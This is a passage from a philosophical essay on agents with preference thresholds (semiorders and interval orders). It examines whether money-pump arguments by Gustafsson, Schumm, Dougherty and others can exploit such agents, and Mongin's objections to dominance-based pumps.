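The constant threshold does limit how bad a single choice can be. If the agent never takes an option when it strictly prefers another available one, the expected utility of its choice is within δ of the best available. From High, Middle and Low, it will choose High, which is the maximum, or Middle, which falls short by 0.6.

This connects threshold agents to the epsilon-equilibrium, an idea in game theory that the economist Roy Radner studied in 1980. In a Nash equilibrium, no player would gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. An epsilon-equilibrium is looser and allows possible gains of up to a small amount ε. Dalkıran and colleagues showed that their theorem gives this notion a basis in preferences. If every player has a linear utility function and a constant threshold, the situations in which no player strictly prefers to change strategy are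 exactly Radner's equilibria, with each player's threshold in place of ε. Dalkıran relates this to Herbert Simon's view that people settle for what is close enough to optimal.

Small thresholds can greatly change the outcome of a game. In one game, two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2.6 and the other player gets 0.4. Defecting always adds 0.6 to a player's own payoff, so two ordinary maximizers defect and get 1 each. With a threshold of 1, neither player strictly prefers defecting, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because the agents' preferences do not determine what they will do.

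Dalkıran extends a standard result about the design of institutions in the same way. A planner wants one outcome if people have certain preferences and a different outcome if they have others, and has to rely on what people report. A set of rules can produce the right outcome in equilibrium in both cases only if there is an alternative lottery that some person strictly prefers to the first outcome in the second case but not in the first. An arbitrarily small change in utilities may be enough to create that preference in an ordinary maximizer, but for a threshold agent the difference in expected utility has to cross the threshold.

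The one-threshold limit applies to each choice separately, so an agent making a series of choices may fall short by up to one threshold at every step.

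## Does the ordinary money pump work on a threshold agent?

The classic money pump does not work on a threshold agent, because it needs a cycle of strict preferences and a threshold agent has none. The agent can still lose without limit if it will swap what it holds for anything it does not rank lower. If it swaps only for things it strictly prefers, it never loses, but it may miss large gains that come in small steps.

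### Why the classic pump fails

In the classic pump, the agent strictly prefers what it receives at every exchange, yet it ends with a worse version of what it started with. This cannot happen when strict preferences form an interval order, because they are then transitive: if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then u(A) > u(B) + δ(B) ≥ u(B) > u(C) + δ(C), so A ≻ C. So after any number of strictly preferred exchanges, the agent strictly prefers its final holding to its first. The final holding can't be the first one again, since that would require u(A) > u(A) + δ(A), and it can't be a worse version of the first one either. Any series of exchanges that ends in a worse version must include at least one that the agent's preferences do not require.

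Suppose the agent holds High, worth 1.2. A trader offers Middle for High, then Low for Middle, then High for Low plus a fee. If the fee is worth less than 0.2, the agent's preferences require the last exchange, because High minus the fee is still worth over 1 more than Low. But the agent only holds Low if it has made the first two exchanges, and its preferences don't require either of them.

The reordered pump that Gustafsson uses against agents with foresight fails for a similar reason. An agent holding A can first pay a fee to keep A and end the trading. If it refuses, the trader offers B, and if it refuses B, the trader offers C. An agent with the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A foresees that it would take C over A at the end, and so would take B over C before that. It pays the fee because refusing would leave it with B, which it likes less than A minus the fee. For a threshold agent, with High, Low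 and Middle as A, B and C, this reasoning fails at the final offer, because the agent does not prefer Middle to High. Gustafsson accepts that these pumps do not work against intransitive preferences without a cycle, and turns to other pumps designed to create one.

### Losing by small steps

Gustafsson calls a pump forcing if rationality requires the agent, given its preferences, to go along with it at every step. In a non-forcing pump, going along is never irrational, but at some step declining is also rational. Whether a non-forcing pump works therefore depends on what the agent does when it has no strict preference.

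Under a permissive rule, the agent accepts any swap unless it strictly prefers what it already holds. The essay *Money pumping* assumes this kind of behaviour when it defines a pump as a series of trades that are each "indifferent or advantageous" to the agent. The rule is harmless for an ordinary maximizer, because a chain of indifferent swaps leads it only to something equally good. For an agent with a threshold of 1, the chain can leave it with steadily worse items, for example if it starts with an item worth 10 and each new offer is worth 0.6 less than the last.

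| Swap | Given up | Received | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 9.4 | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

After the second swap, the agent strictly prefers the item it started with, although neither swap went against a preference. After n swaps it has lost 0.6n, so the loss grows without limit. A smaller threshold slows the loss but doesn't stop it. With a threshold of 0.01, a trader needs at least 100 swaps to take one unit of value. Gilboa and Lapson argue on other grounds, in *Aggregation of Semi-Orders*, that preferences with transitive indifference are not a good approximation to semiorders. The unlimited loss, even at a small threshold, is another reason to think so.

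Gustafsson considers non-forcing pumps poor schemes for exploitation. The agent may decline at any point, and the trader may by then have only exchanged one item for another. This objection is weaker when the trader can keep making offers. If the agent tosses a coin whenever it has no preference, and each offer is worth 0.6 less than its current holding, the agent loses 0.3 per offer on average, or about 6 over twenty offers.

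### Repeated small sacrifices

Philosophers usually discuss losses of this kind through a puzzle that Warren Quinn published in 1990. A person wears a machine that delivers a constant electric current, set by a dial with positions from 0 to 1,000. Once a week the wearer may turn the dial up by one position in return for $10,000, but may never turn it back. The wearer can't feel the difference between neighbouring positions, so taking the money always seems worthwhile. But at position 1,000 the pain is so bad that the wearer would give back all the money to return to 0.

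*Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (Voorhoeve and Binmore, 2005) defends transitivity against this example by arguing that neighbouring positions can't all feel the same. Suppose the wearer records the level of discomfort many times at each position, and two positions count as feeling the same when their records contain the same mix of levels. If every position felt the same as the next, position 1,000 would feel the same as position 0, and it plainly does not. So the mix must change between some pair of neighbouring positions, perhaps from an 18% chance of slight discomfort to 19%, and the wearer can ask whether $10,000 is worth that change.

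A threshold agent is still possible despite their argument, because its utility does fall at every step and it merely fails to act on the fall. But the argument helps show where intransitive indifference comes from. Voorhoeve and Binmore describe a meter that registers only whole kilovolts. As the voltage rises in tiny steps, the reading must jump from 0 to 1 somewhere, even though the meter is imprecise. An agent that compared options by first rounding each value down to a whole number would have transitive indifference. It would refuse to swap 10 for 9.4, because the readings are 10 and 9, and under the permissive rule it could never lose as much as one unit in total. Limited precision allows larger losses here only when the agent compares options in pairs and ignores small differences.

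In a revised version of the puzzle, the wearer can feel the extra pain but treats it as negligible compared with the money. Voorhoeve and Binmore identify this as similarity-based choice, which the psychologist Amos Tversky studied in experiments. People who choose this way ignore the respects in which two options are similar and decide by the others. Suppose a committee scores three job applicants and treats scores that differ by 1 or less as similar.

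| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

X and Y are similar in intelligence, so the committee picks X because X has more experience, and it picks Y over Z for the same reason. X and Z are not similar in either respect. If the committee puts intelligence first in such cases, it picks Z over X, which completes a cycle of strict preferences and lets the classic pump work. If the committee instead added up each candidate's scores, the totals for X, Y and Z would be 8, 7 and 6. With a threshold of 1, it would prefer X to Z and have no preference in the other two comparisons, as with High, Middle and Low. A threshold agent is therefore safe from the classic pump only because its threshold applies to overall value. An agent with a separate threshold for each thing it cares about may have cycles.

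Voorhoeve and Binmore accept that similarity-based choice saves effort and does little harm in most settings. But Tversky's subjects typically thought they had made a mistake when he told them their choices were intransitive. As a remedy, Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest comparing each option with a distant one. The wearer could ask what payment would make position 0 as good as position 11, and what payment would make it as good as position 749. This assigns each position a sum of money, so the resulting order is transitive. A threshold agent can do something similar by consulting its trace, which ranks two close options by how each compares with other options.

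Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, disagrees with them. In Baumann's example, someone can have coffee with 1 grain of sugar and a payment of 1 cent, 2 grains and 2 cents, and so on up to 10,000 grains and $100. The person can't taste one extra grain, so the extra cent makes them prefer each cup to the one before, but the last is so disgusting that they prefer the first. Baumann thinks these preferences are rational, and answers the money pump objection by saying that a rational person would stop trading once they realized what was going on. Baumann adds that pumps are just as easy to build against intransitive indifference, which many people accept. But a trader can build a forcing pump against the coffee drinker, whose preferences are strict at every step, while the ordinary pump against a threshold agent is only non-forcing.

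Philosophers also dispute whether Quinn's puzzle is merely an instance of the sorites paradox. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue that it is not, but Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, finds their argument ineffective. The answer does not affect the threshold agent's losses, because the items have precise values of 10, 9.4 and 8.8.

### Accepting only strict improvements

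Gustafsson argues that if a series of choices is irrational, the fault lies in the agent's preferences or beliefs, or in at least one of the choices. On this view, someone who thinks threshold preferences are rational has to blame the swaps. The agent can then avoid the fault by accepting a swap only if it strictly prefers what it would receive.

With a constant threshold δ, an agent that follows the strict rule never ends with a less valuable holding than it started with, because every swap it accepts raises the value of its holding by more than δ. After k ≥ 1 swaps, it has gained more than kδ.

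The agent also ends within δ of the best offer, however many offers there are, provided that they do not depend on its earlier choices. To see this, let M be the value of the best offer. When that offer comes, there are two possibilities:

- The agent accepts, and its holding is then worth M.
- The agent refuses, which means that its holding is already worth at least M − δ.

Later swaps can only raise the value of what the agent holds, so it finishes with at least M − δ. Suppose the agent starts with an item worth 0, has a threshold of 1, and receives offers worth 0.9, 1.8 and 2.7.

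| Offer | Current holding | Difference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | refuse |
| 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | accept |
| 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 | refuse |

The threshold agent ends with 1.8, which is 0.9 below the best offer. An ordinary maximizer would accept all three offers and end with 2.7. The threshold agent would also have reached 2.7 if that offer had come first.

Requiring that offers not depend on earlier choices also rules out some fees. Suppose the agent pays 98 for an item worth 100, and the trader then offers one worth 101 for nothing. After the payment, the two holdings are worth 2 and 3, so the agent refuses and ends with 2, when it could have had 101 by waiting. An ordinary maximizer that takes each offer as it comes would also pay the 98 and would end with 3, so the loss is due mainly to a lack of foresight.

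If thresholds vary between options, the shortfall can be as large as the largest threshold. An owner of the house known only from photographs, which could be worth anywhere from 0 to 4.5, would refuse to swap it for the best surveyed house, which is worth between 4 and 4.5. If the photographed house is worth 0, the owner misses a gain of at least 4. The strict rule still prevents losses, because the owner accepts only houses that are worth more than the current one wherever in the two ranges the true values lie.

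### Gains that unlock further gains

The bound fails when the agent has to accept one offer to receive the next. Suppose it starts with 0, and the trader offers 0.6. The trader will offer 1.2 only if the agent accepts 0.6, then 1.8 only if it accepts 1.2, and so on. Learning an instrument can be like this, if each practice session makes too little difference to notice but prepares the player for the next.

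An agent that follows the strict rule refuses the first offer, because 0.6 is below its threshold, and so never receives the later ones. It forgoes 6 with ten steps and 0.6n with n steps, so the loss has no upper limit. If the same ten offers came whatever the agent did, it would refuse 0.6, accept 1.2, refuse 1.8, accept 2.4, and continue alternating until it accepted 6 at the last offer. An agent that follows the permissive rule would accept every offer in both cases.

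The agent that never climbs has not paid for anything it could have kept for free, so this is not a money pump. Gustafsson argues that failing to take a sure gain should not count as a sign of irrationality, because even agents with impeccable preferences can't always avoid it. For example, an agent might face an endless series of offers, each adding some money, and have to return everything and pay a penalty if it accepts them all. Wherever it stops, it could have had more by stopping one offer later. But this defence does not cover a ladder with ten steps, which has a best stopping place that an ordinary maximizer reaches. If each step only adds something the agent cares about, staying at the bottom is a dominated strategy. The first premise of the coherence argument covers all dominated strategies, whether or not anyone profits from them.

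### Can a payment be too small?

Suppose the cycle from High to Middle to Low and back to High ends with a fee worth 0.15. The agent does not strictly prefer High to High with 0.15 deducted, so it would not act to avoid the loss from one round. Gustafsson's principle against exploitation applies only when the agent strictly prefers the original to the soured version, so it does not rule out a single round.

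The agent also violates the principle that, whenever A ≻ B, there is a souring A⁻ with A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B. No souring of High can do this, because it would have to be worth less than 0.2 to be strictly worse than High and more than 1 to be strictly better than Low. Such a souring can exist only if A and B differ by more than two thresholds. But if the agent follows the permissive rule and goes round seven times, its small payments add up to 1.05, and it would then strictly prefer never to have started.

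Another objection is that an agent might strictly prefer A to B by so little that it would not give up even the smallest coin to get A instead. Gustafsson answers that the trader can ask for a small chance of a payment. *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* replies that arbitrarily small chances may not exist either, since someone needs a physical way to produce them. The essay concedes that this probably matters little, because an agent with such faint preferences is almost indistinguishable from an indifferent one. A commenter suggested using a cheap lottery ticket with odds of about one in a billion, which the agent pays for only if the ticket wins.

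This dispute is about agents with cyclic preferences. A trader can exploit a threshold agent that follows the permissive rule without relying on tiny payments, because the agent will accept a loss of up to the threshold at each swap. Even if the smallest coin were worth more than the threshold, the trader could still offer goods whose values differ by less than that.

### Rules that consider only the current swap

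Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, says that the classic pump is not enough to defend transitivity because it covers only cycles of strict preference. This is correct for threshold agents, so showing that their preferences force them into losses requires a different pump.

The descending offers and the ladder do support the weaker conclusion that an agent will do badly on at least one of them if it decides each swap only by whether it strictly prefers the offer, strictly prefers its current holding, or neither. Such an agent must treat a gain of 0.6 and a loss of 0.6 in the same way, since it has no strict preference in either case. If it accepts these swaps, a trader can lead it downwards without limit, and if it refuses them, it never climbs the ladder. Tossing a coin does not help, because the agent still loses 0.3 per descending offer on average, and if one refusal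 ends the ladder's offers, it climbs only one step on average, however long the ladder is.

An ordinary maximizer accepts every gain of 0.6 and refuses every loss of 0.6. A threshold agent can do the same only by using something besides its preference between the two options being swapped, such as a comparison with a third option, a memory of what it has given up, or a forecast of later offers.

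## Can a stronger money pump force a threshold agent to lose?

The stronger pumps force a loss if the agent applies its threshold separately to each part of an option, such as each item in a bundle or each possible outcome of a gamble, but not if it first adds up the parts and applies its threshold to the total.

A threshold agent has no cycle of strict preferences, so all of these pumps rely on further principles that philosophers have proposed a rational agent should accept. These principles would turn the agent's pattern of High ≻ Low, Low ~ Middle and Middle ~ High into a strict cycle. If the principles are sound, the agent must give up its intransitive indifference or be open to the pump.

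### Tipping the balance with a small cost

When a pair of scales is balanced, a small weight on one side tips it. If an agent is indifferent between two options, it seems that a small cost attached to one of them should likewise make it prefer the other. Gustafsson builds a pump on this idea, which goes back to work by Edward McClennen in 1990. It relies on two principles:

- **Continuity.** If X ≻ Y, some souring X⁻ lies strictly between them, so that X ≻ X⁻ ≻ Y.
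- **Tie-breaking.** If X ~ Y and Y ≻ Y⁻, where Y⁻ is a souring of Y, then X ≻ Y⁻.

The argument applies each principle twice:

1. High ≻ Low, so by continuity there is a souring with High ≻ High⁻ ≻ Low.
2. Middle ~ High and High ≻ High⁻, so by tie-breaking Middle ≻ High⁻.
3. By continuity again, there is a souring with Middle ≻ Middle⁻ ≻ High⁻.
4. Low ~ Middle and Middle ≻ Middle⁻, so by tie-breaking Low ≻ Middle⁻.

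The result is the cycle Low ≻ Middle⁻ ≻ High⁻ ≻ Low.

Gustafsson objected to such arguments in 2010, arguing that the tie-breaking principle is a special case of transitivity and so assumes part of what the pump is meant to prove. Someone might prefer a free trip to Boston to the same trip for a dollar, yet be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and either Boston trip. Anyone who finds these preferences reasonable already rejects the tie-breaking principle.

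For an agent with a constant threshold, the argument fails at its first step, because no souring of High lies strictly between High and Low. This is true whatever numbers produce the pattern, as we can derive from the definition of a semiorder:

- Suppose that High ≻ High⁻ ≻ Low, and that Middle is unranked against both High and Low.
- If Middle ≻ High⁻, then Middle ≻ Low, because strict preference is transitive. If High⁻ ≻ Middle, then High ≻ Middle for the same reason. Both conclusions contradict what we supposed, so Middle is unranked against High⁻ too.
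- Middle is therefore unranked against a chain of three options. This is the pattern "three plus one", which no semiorder contains.

An interval order can contain High ≻ High⁻ ≻ Low, as continuity requires, with Middle unranked against all three. This happens if the agent values High at exactly 1.2, High⁻ at exactly 1.1 and Low at exactly 0, but knows only that Middle is worth something between 0 and 1.2. However, the tie-breaking principle requires Middle ≻ High⁻, which the derivation has ruled out. So no threshold agent with the High, Middle and Low pattern can satisfy both continuity and tie-breaking, because a semiorder agent lacks the souring High⁻, and an interval-order agent that has one does not prefer Middle to it.

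Gustafsson extends the method to longer chains of options, for which a semiorder agent can satisfy continuity. Suppose five options are worth 2.4, 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 0. The agent prefers the best to the worst by a wide enough margin that a souring of the best, worth 1.2, lies strictly between them. The tie-breaking principle then requires the agent to prefer the option worth 1.8 to this souring, but the agent lacks that preference because the two differ by only 0.6.

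The comparison with scales is misleading because a threshold agent can be indifferent between options of unequal value. High is worth 0.6 more than Middle. A cost of 1.1 reduces High to 0.1, which is 0.5 less than Middle, but the difference is too small for the agent to notice.

Gustafsson also offers a version of continuity with probabilities, to allow for agents that care only about discrete units, such as the smallest noticeable differences in pleasure. On this version, if X ≻ Y, then some lottery between X and a souring of X is also preferred to Y. A threshold agent satisfies this condition. If High⁻ is worth 0.1, a lottery with a 90% chance of High and a 10% chance of High⁻ is worth 1.09, which is enough for the agent to prefer it to Low. But the lottery is worth only 0.11 less than High, so the agent doesn't prefer High to it, and the tie-breaking principle doesn't apply. A tie-breaking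 principle strong enough to continue the argument would have to make the agent prefer Middle, worth 0.6, to a lottery worth 1.09.

Gustafsson also has a pump that does not need the tie-breaking principle, but it works only when strict preference is not transitive, as in A ≻ B ≻ C ~ A. Gustafsson acknowledges that it fails when the agent is also indifferent between B and C, as the threshold agent is. Gustafsson's other reply is that indifference that persists when one option is made slightly worse is no better than a preferential gap, and can be exploited by the pump used against such gaps.

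### Boxes of coloured balls

In 1987 the philosopher George Schumm tried to produce a cycle without sourings by combining several goods. Each of three boxes contains a red, a green and a blue ball. Among balls of any one colour, the agent's preferences follow the pattern of High, Middle and Low. The following values fit the example.

| Box | Red ball | Green ball | Blue ball | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
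| 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Suppose the agent compares the boxes colour by colour with a threshold of 1. Box 1 has a noticeably better red ball than box 2. Its green and blue balls are each worse by 0.6, too little for the agent to notice, so the agent prefers box 1. In the same way, it prefers box 2 to box 3 because of the green ball, and box 3 to box 1 because of the blue ball, so its strict preferences form a cycle.

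An agent that adds up the values of the balls before applying its threshold values every box at 1.8. It has no preference between any two boxes, so its preferences don't form a cycle. Yet the two agents have the same preferences about single balls.

Schumm concluded that no one can plausibly give up the transitivity of indifference and keep the transitivity of strict preference. Mongin, following Hansson and Gustafsson, objects that the example doesn't show this, because it requires nine different objects and the same intransitive pattern in each of three dimensions, and so covers only some agents. The table suggests a more basic objection, that even when these conditions are met, the cycle depends on how the agent combines the colours.

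People sometimes compare options part by part. Baumann describes Fred, who plans to buy a slice of pizza for $2. He switches to spaghetti for $4, since an extra $2 hardly matters to him, and then to saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6, for the same reason. But a $4 difference does matter to him, so he goes back to the pizza. Baumann values each improvement in the food at 0.3 and counts each extra $2 as a loss of 0.001, so Fred gains 0.299 at each of the first two steps. Returning to pizza loses him 0.6 in quality, but the $4 he saves counts for 0.799, so he gains another 0.199. Baumann defends this cycle too, and regards a threshold on one dimension as the extreme case, in which the smallest differences count for nothing.

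Fred values $4 at 0.002 if he spends it in two steps and at 0.799 if he saves it in one. An agent that applies its threshold to total value has no such discrepancy, because its two unnoticed losses of 0.6 add up to exactly the 1.2 that it notices.

Gilboa and Lapson (1995) study how semiorders on whole bundles relate to semiorders on their parts. They find that, in a suitable framework, a form of expected utility follows from weaker axioms when the agent's preferences are semiorders than when its indifference is transitive. An agent can therefore be intransitively indifferent about the parts and still combine them in an orderly way.

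### Gustafsson's gambles

In 2010 Gustafsson replaced the colours with uncertain events, so that three outcomes are enough. Exactly one of three events will happen, and each gamble gives a different outcome in each event. Suppose the events are equally likely.

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | High | Low | Middle | 0.6 |
| G2 | Low | Middle | High | 0.6 |
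| G3 | Middle | High | Low | 0.6 |

The argument uses a dominance principle, under which an agent should prefer one gamble to another if it likes the first gamble's outcome at least as much in every event and strictly prefers that outcome in some event with positive probability. Here, the agent counts as liking two outcomes equally if it strictly prefers neither.

G1 beats G2 by this principle. In event 1, G1 gives High where G2 gives Low, and the agent strictly prefers High. In the other two events, the agent has no preference between the outcomes. Similarly, G2 beats G3 because of event 3, and G3 beats G1 because of event 2, which completes the cycle G1 ≻ G2 ≻ G3 ≻ G1. Gustafsson considers this argument better than the one from sourings because the usual counterexamples to transitivity, such as the trips to Austin and Boston, are not counterexamples to the dominance principle. Gustafsson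 therefore thinks the argument does not beg the question.

An agent that applies its threshold to expected value is a counterexample, however. If it exchanges G2 for G1, it gains 1.2 in one event and loses 0.6 in each of the other two. The change in expected value is

⅓ × 1.2 − ⅓ × 0.6 − ⅓ × 0.6 = 0.

It therefore has no preference between any two of the gambles, including G1 and G2, and it rejects the dominance principle. The same is true of all the agents in the theorems about linear utility with a threshold. Those theorems concern preferences over lotteries, and the three gambles are the same lottery, which gives a one-third chance of each outcome. To prefer G1 to G2, an agent would have to care about which event brings which outcome, as well as its chances of getting each.

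Gustafsson requires only that each event have a positive probability, so a trader could make the events unequally likely. The gambles would then differ in expected value, perhaps by enough for the agent to prefer one to another. There would still be no cycle, since each strict preference would be for a gamble with a higher expected value.

### Ten laps around the cycle

An agent that applies its threshold outcome by outcome has the cycle, and a trader can exploit it. Suppose the agent holds G1. The trader offers G3 in exchange, then G2, then G1 again, and charges a fee worth 0.1 for each swap.

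Each swap improves the outcome by 1.2 in one event and worsens it by 0.6 in the other two. After the fee, the gain is 1.1 and each loss is 0.7. Only the gain exceeds the threshold, so the agent strictly prefers to swap. The same is true for any fee below 0.2.

| Laps | Swaps | Total fees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 30 | 3.0 |

After ten laps, the agent holds G1 again and has lost 3, which is two and a half times the difference between High and Low. It does not notice the total loss during the first three laps. By the end of the fourth, the fees exceed its threshold, and it would strictly prefer never to have started. But its next decision is the same as before, because it cannot recover the fees it has paid and they reduce both of its options equally. The next swap again offers a gain of 1.1 in one event.

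Foresight doesn't stop this agent from losing money. Suppose a trader announces thirty offers in advance. The agent can accept any one of them, which ends the trading, or refuse them all and keep G1 without paying a fee. The last offer is G3 for a fee of 0.1, the one before it is G2 for 0.2, the one before that is G1 for 0.3, and so on back to the first offer, G1 for 3.0. At the last offer, the agent would prefer G3 with a fee of 0.1 to G1 with no fee. It can foresee this, so at the second-last offer it would accept G2 with a fee of 0.2. The same reasoning applies at every earlier offer. At the first, the agent must choose between G1 with a fee of 3.0 and G2 with a fee of 2.9, and it pays 3.0 for a gamble it already has. Gustafsson describes a "ruinous" pump with the same structure, in which someone with cyclic preferences pays over $1,000,000.

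Some philosophers distrust this backward reasoning because it can require an agent to predict that it will choose rationally even after it has made mistakes. Gustafsson designed the reordered pump to avoid this problem, and Dougherty avoids it in another way in *A Deluxe Money Pump*. In Dougherty's example, Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She owns a pint of each. A trader offers her strawberry for vanilla and a small payment, chocolate for strawberry, and vanilla for chocolate. If she accepts all three trades, she has the same three pints and less money. Yet she prefers to accept each trade whatever she does about the other two, so she can decide without predicting her later choices.

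The same trap works on the outcome-by-outcome agent. Suppose it owns G1, G2 and G3, and the trader offers the three swaps for 0.1 each. How much a swap changes the agent's total holding in each event doesn't depend on what else it has agreed to, so it always prefers to accept. It ends with the same three gambles and 0.3 less, and the trader can repeat the offers.

Dougherty's argument applies only if the agent ranks the items the same way whatever else it owns, and if one decision does not cause another. If refusing the first trade would make Jones refuse the others, she should refuse it. The outcome-by-outcome agent meets the first condition if the values of its holdings add up within each event, and the second if it decides every trade on its preferences alone.

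### Mongin's objections

Mongin raises two objections to Gustafsson's gambles, both of which could help an agent that compares gambles outcome by outcome.

The milder one concerns probability. The dominance principle requires the agent to give each of the three events a positive probability, and the trader cannot choose the agent's probabilities. Even if the trader uses a roulette wheel, the agent may not believe that it works as advertised. If the agent thinks event 1 is impossible, the cycle loses the preference for G1 over G2. Mongin says the remaining preferences, G2 ≻ G3 ≻ G1 in our labels, form a well-behaved order.

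This overstates how much the agent gains. Mongin also assumes that an agent is indifferent between two gambles when it is indifferent between their outcomes in every event. Once the agent considers event 1 impossible, it is therefore indifferent between G1 and G2. So G2 ≻ G3 ≻ G1 ~ G2, and its strict preferences are still not transitive. A trader can charge 0.1 for each of the two preferred swaps and offer the third for free. The pump is no longer forcing, but an agent that follows the permissive rule loses 0.2 per lap. A money-pump argument also requires only one possible situation in which the agent would lose, so the trader needs just one device whose outcomes the agent considers possible.

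Mongin's deeper objection is that the agent's preferences about the outcomes may depend on the event. Suppose a rock climber is choosing between three mountains for next year: Mont Blanc (4,810 m), Monte Rosa (4,633 m) and Gran Paradiso (4,061 m). The climber does not yet know how fit they will be. If they are in excellent condition, all three climbs will be equally dull, and if they are in mediocre condition, all three will be equally horrendous. If they are in fair condition, they will care which mountain they climb only when the heights are far enough apart, so they will prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso and have no other preference.

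Suppose the three gambles pay out according to the climber's condition. The agent now has no strict preference in two of the three events, so the dominance and indifference principles together give only one strict preference between gambles, and the pump needs three. Event-dependence is an obstacle here because some events leave the agent with no preference. Mongin points out that a different set of bets can restore the cycle if an event merely reverses a preference, as when a superstitious agent ranks the outcomes the other way if a roulette wheel stops on blue. In our table, we can exchange High and Low in the column for that event.

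Mongin argues that the trader cannot use a roulette wheel and ignore the climber's condition, because a state of the world must specify everything the agent is uncertain about. With three colours and three conditions there are nine states, and each colour covers states in which the climber has different preferences. Mongin concludes that knowing only the colour does not determine the climber's preferences.

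But Mongin also allows that the climber's original preferences may already be averages over the three conditions. In that case, if the wheel is independent of the climber's condition, learning the colour gives the climber no reason to change these averages. Given red, they still prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso and have no preference in the other two comparisons. Gustafsson's later statement of the dominance principle covers this case, because it compares what the gambles offer given each event, and what they offer can be uncertain, so on this reading the wheel restores the cycle.

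Mongin concludes that the pump is valid but limited in scope, which seems fair if the climber's preferences hold in only one condition. An agent that applies its threshold to total expected value needs neither objection, because it has no cycle even when the events are equally likely and its preferences are the same in each.

### Is it a mistake to reject dominance?

Such an agent is safe from the pump because it rejects the dominance principle, and one could reply that rejecting such a widely accepted principle is irrational. Mongin notes that the principle has caused trouble in game theory, where players who apply it repeatedly can rule out very natural equilibria, but finds that this doesn't affect Gustafsson's argument because the agent in it is not playing against anyone.

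The agent's departure from the principle is limited, as we can work out from the definition of a constant threshold:

- **Improvements in every event.** If the agent strictly prefers one gamble's outcome in every event, each difference exceeds 1, so the average does too and the agent prefers that gamble. Mongin describes this weaker dominance principle as universally endorsed.
- **Indifference in every event.** If no event contains a difference of more than 1, neither does the average, so the agent satisfies Mongin's indifference principle.
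- **No reversals.** If one gamble is noticeably better in some event, and no more than 1 worse in any other, then its expected value falls short by less than 1. The agent may fail to prefer it, but never prefers the other gamble.

So the agent disobeys the dominance principle only when it notices an improvement in some events and has no preference in the rest. In some of these cases, obeying would be a bad idea. For example, suppose a swap gains 1.2 with a probability of 1% and loses 0.9 with a probability of 99%. The agent notices the gain but not the loss, so the principle requires it to prefer to swap, even though swapping lowers expected value by 0.879. Over a hundred such swaps, the agent would expect to lose 87.9, which is large enough for it to notice.

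The usual reason to accept dominance is that a gamble which does at least as well in every event cannot do worse overall. This reasoning is sound when indifference means equal value. But a threshold agent can be indifferent to a loss of up to 1 in every event, and the dominance principle treats each of these losses as zero. The agent can therefore object to the dominance principle on the same grounds as to the tie-breaking principle.

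A defender of dominance could reply that hidden losses do not matter. Once the event is known, the agent never prefers what the other gamble would have paid, and it may be glad of what it has. If a drinker cares only about taste and can't taste the difference between two cups, it is hard to say what they lose by getting the worse one. This reply works best for a single gamble. It is harder to defend when the agent cares about a sum, because two steps that each lose nothing cannot add up to the loss of 1.2 that separates High from Low. The case for dominance is therefore weakest for agents whose thresholds come from imprecise estimates of something that accumulates, such as money or time.

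The same conflict arises without any uncertainty if we replace events with people. Suppose three policies give each of three people High, Middle or Low in the same rotating pattern. Compared with the next policy, each one makes one person noticeably better off and the other two worse off by too little to notice. Under the Strong Pareto principle in welfare economics, society prefers a policy if someone prefers it and no one prefers the alternative, so society's preferences form a cycle. Alexandrie (2023), in *Two impossibility results for social choice under individual indifference intransitivity*, proves two impossibility theorems about such cases from axioms strictly weaker than Strong Pareto. Mongin's doubts about the agent's probabilities don't apply here, since the policies involve no chance. A planner who adds up the benefits avoids the cycle, because each policy gives a total of 1.8,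 but needs a unit for comparing one person's benefits with another's. The economist Francis Edgeworth suggested in 1881 that the just noticeable difference could help to provide one.

However, small losses cannot excuse every violation of dominance. For example, the agent violates independence when it has no preference between two coin tosses that both pay Middle on tails, though one pays High on heads and the other pays Low. It may therefore take the second toss, which is dominated, even though the first has no hidden loss that would justify the choice. This is a real defect, though the agent loses at most 1 in expected value with each such choice.

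An agent could correct this defect and still have intransitive indifference. It would need a narrower dominance principle, which applies only when the outcomes in each event are either identical or strictly ranked. This principle doesn't apply to Gustafsson's three gambles, since no two of them pay the same outcome in any event. The more general version of Koida's model, in which the threshold depends on how two options differ, allows for such an agent. The agent notices even a slight advantage when one option is better in some respects and worse in none, but compares options coarsely when each is better in some respect.

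With this sensitivity, the agent would prefer High to a coin toss between High and Low, and the coin toss to Low, while Middle remained unranked against all three. This is the "three plus one" pattern, so the agent's preferences would no longer form a semiorder. They would still contain no cycle, because in Koida's model the agent strictly prefers one gamble to another only if the first has a higher expected utility.

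## Is threshold indifference really a gap in the agent's preferences?

Threshold indifference resembles a preferential gap because it persists when one of the options changes slightly. Gustafsson argues that the money pump designed for gaps can exploit any agent with this kind of indifference. This is true of an agent that notices every lost cent but compares unlike goods coarsely. A threshold agent is not vulnerable to the pump, because its preferences cannot contain the pattern the pump requires.

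### Two readings of the same choices

An agent that has no preference between X and Y may be indifferent (X ~ Y), meaning it likes each at least as much as the other, or it may have a preference gap (X ∥ Y), meaning it likes neither at least as much as the other. The agent's attitudes to High, Middle and Low fit either description.

| Comparison | As indifference | As a gap |
|---|---|---|
| High and Low | High ≻ Low | High ≻ Low |
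| High and Middle | High ~ Middle | High ∥ Middle |
| Middle and Low | Middle ~ Low | Middle ∥ Low |
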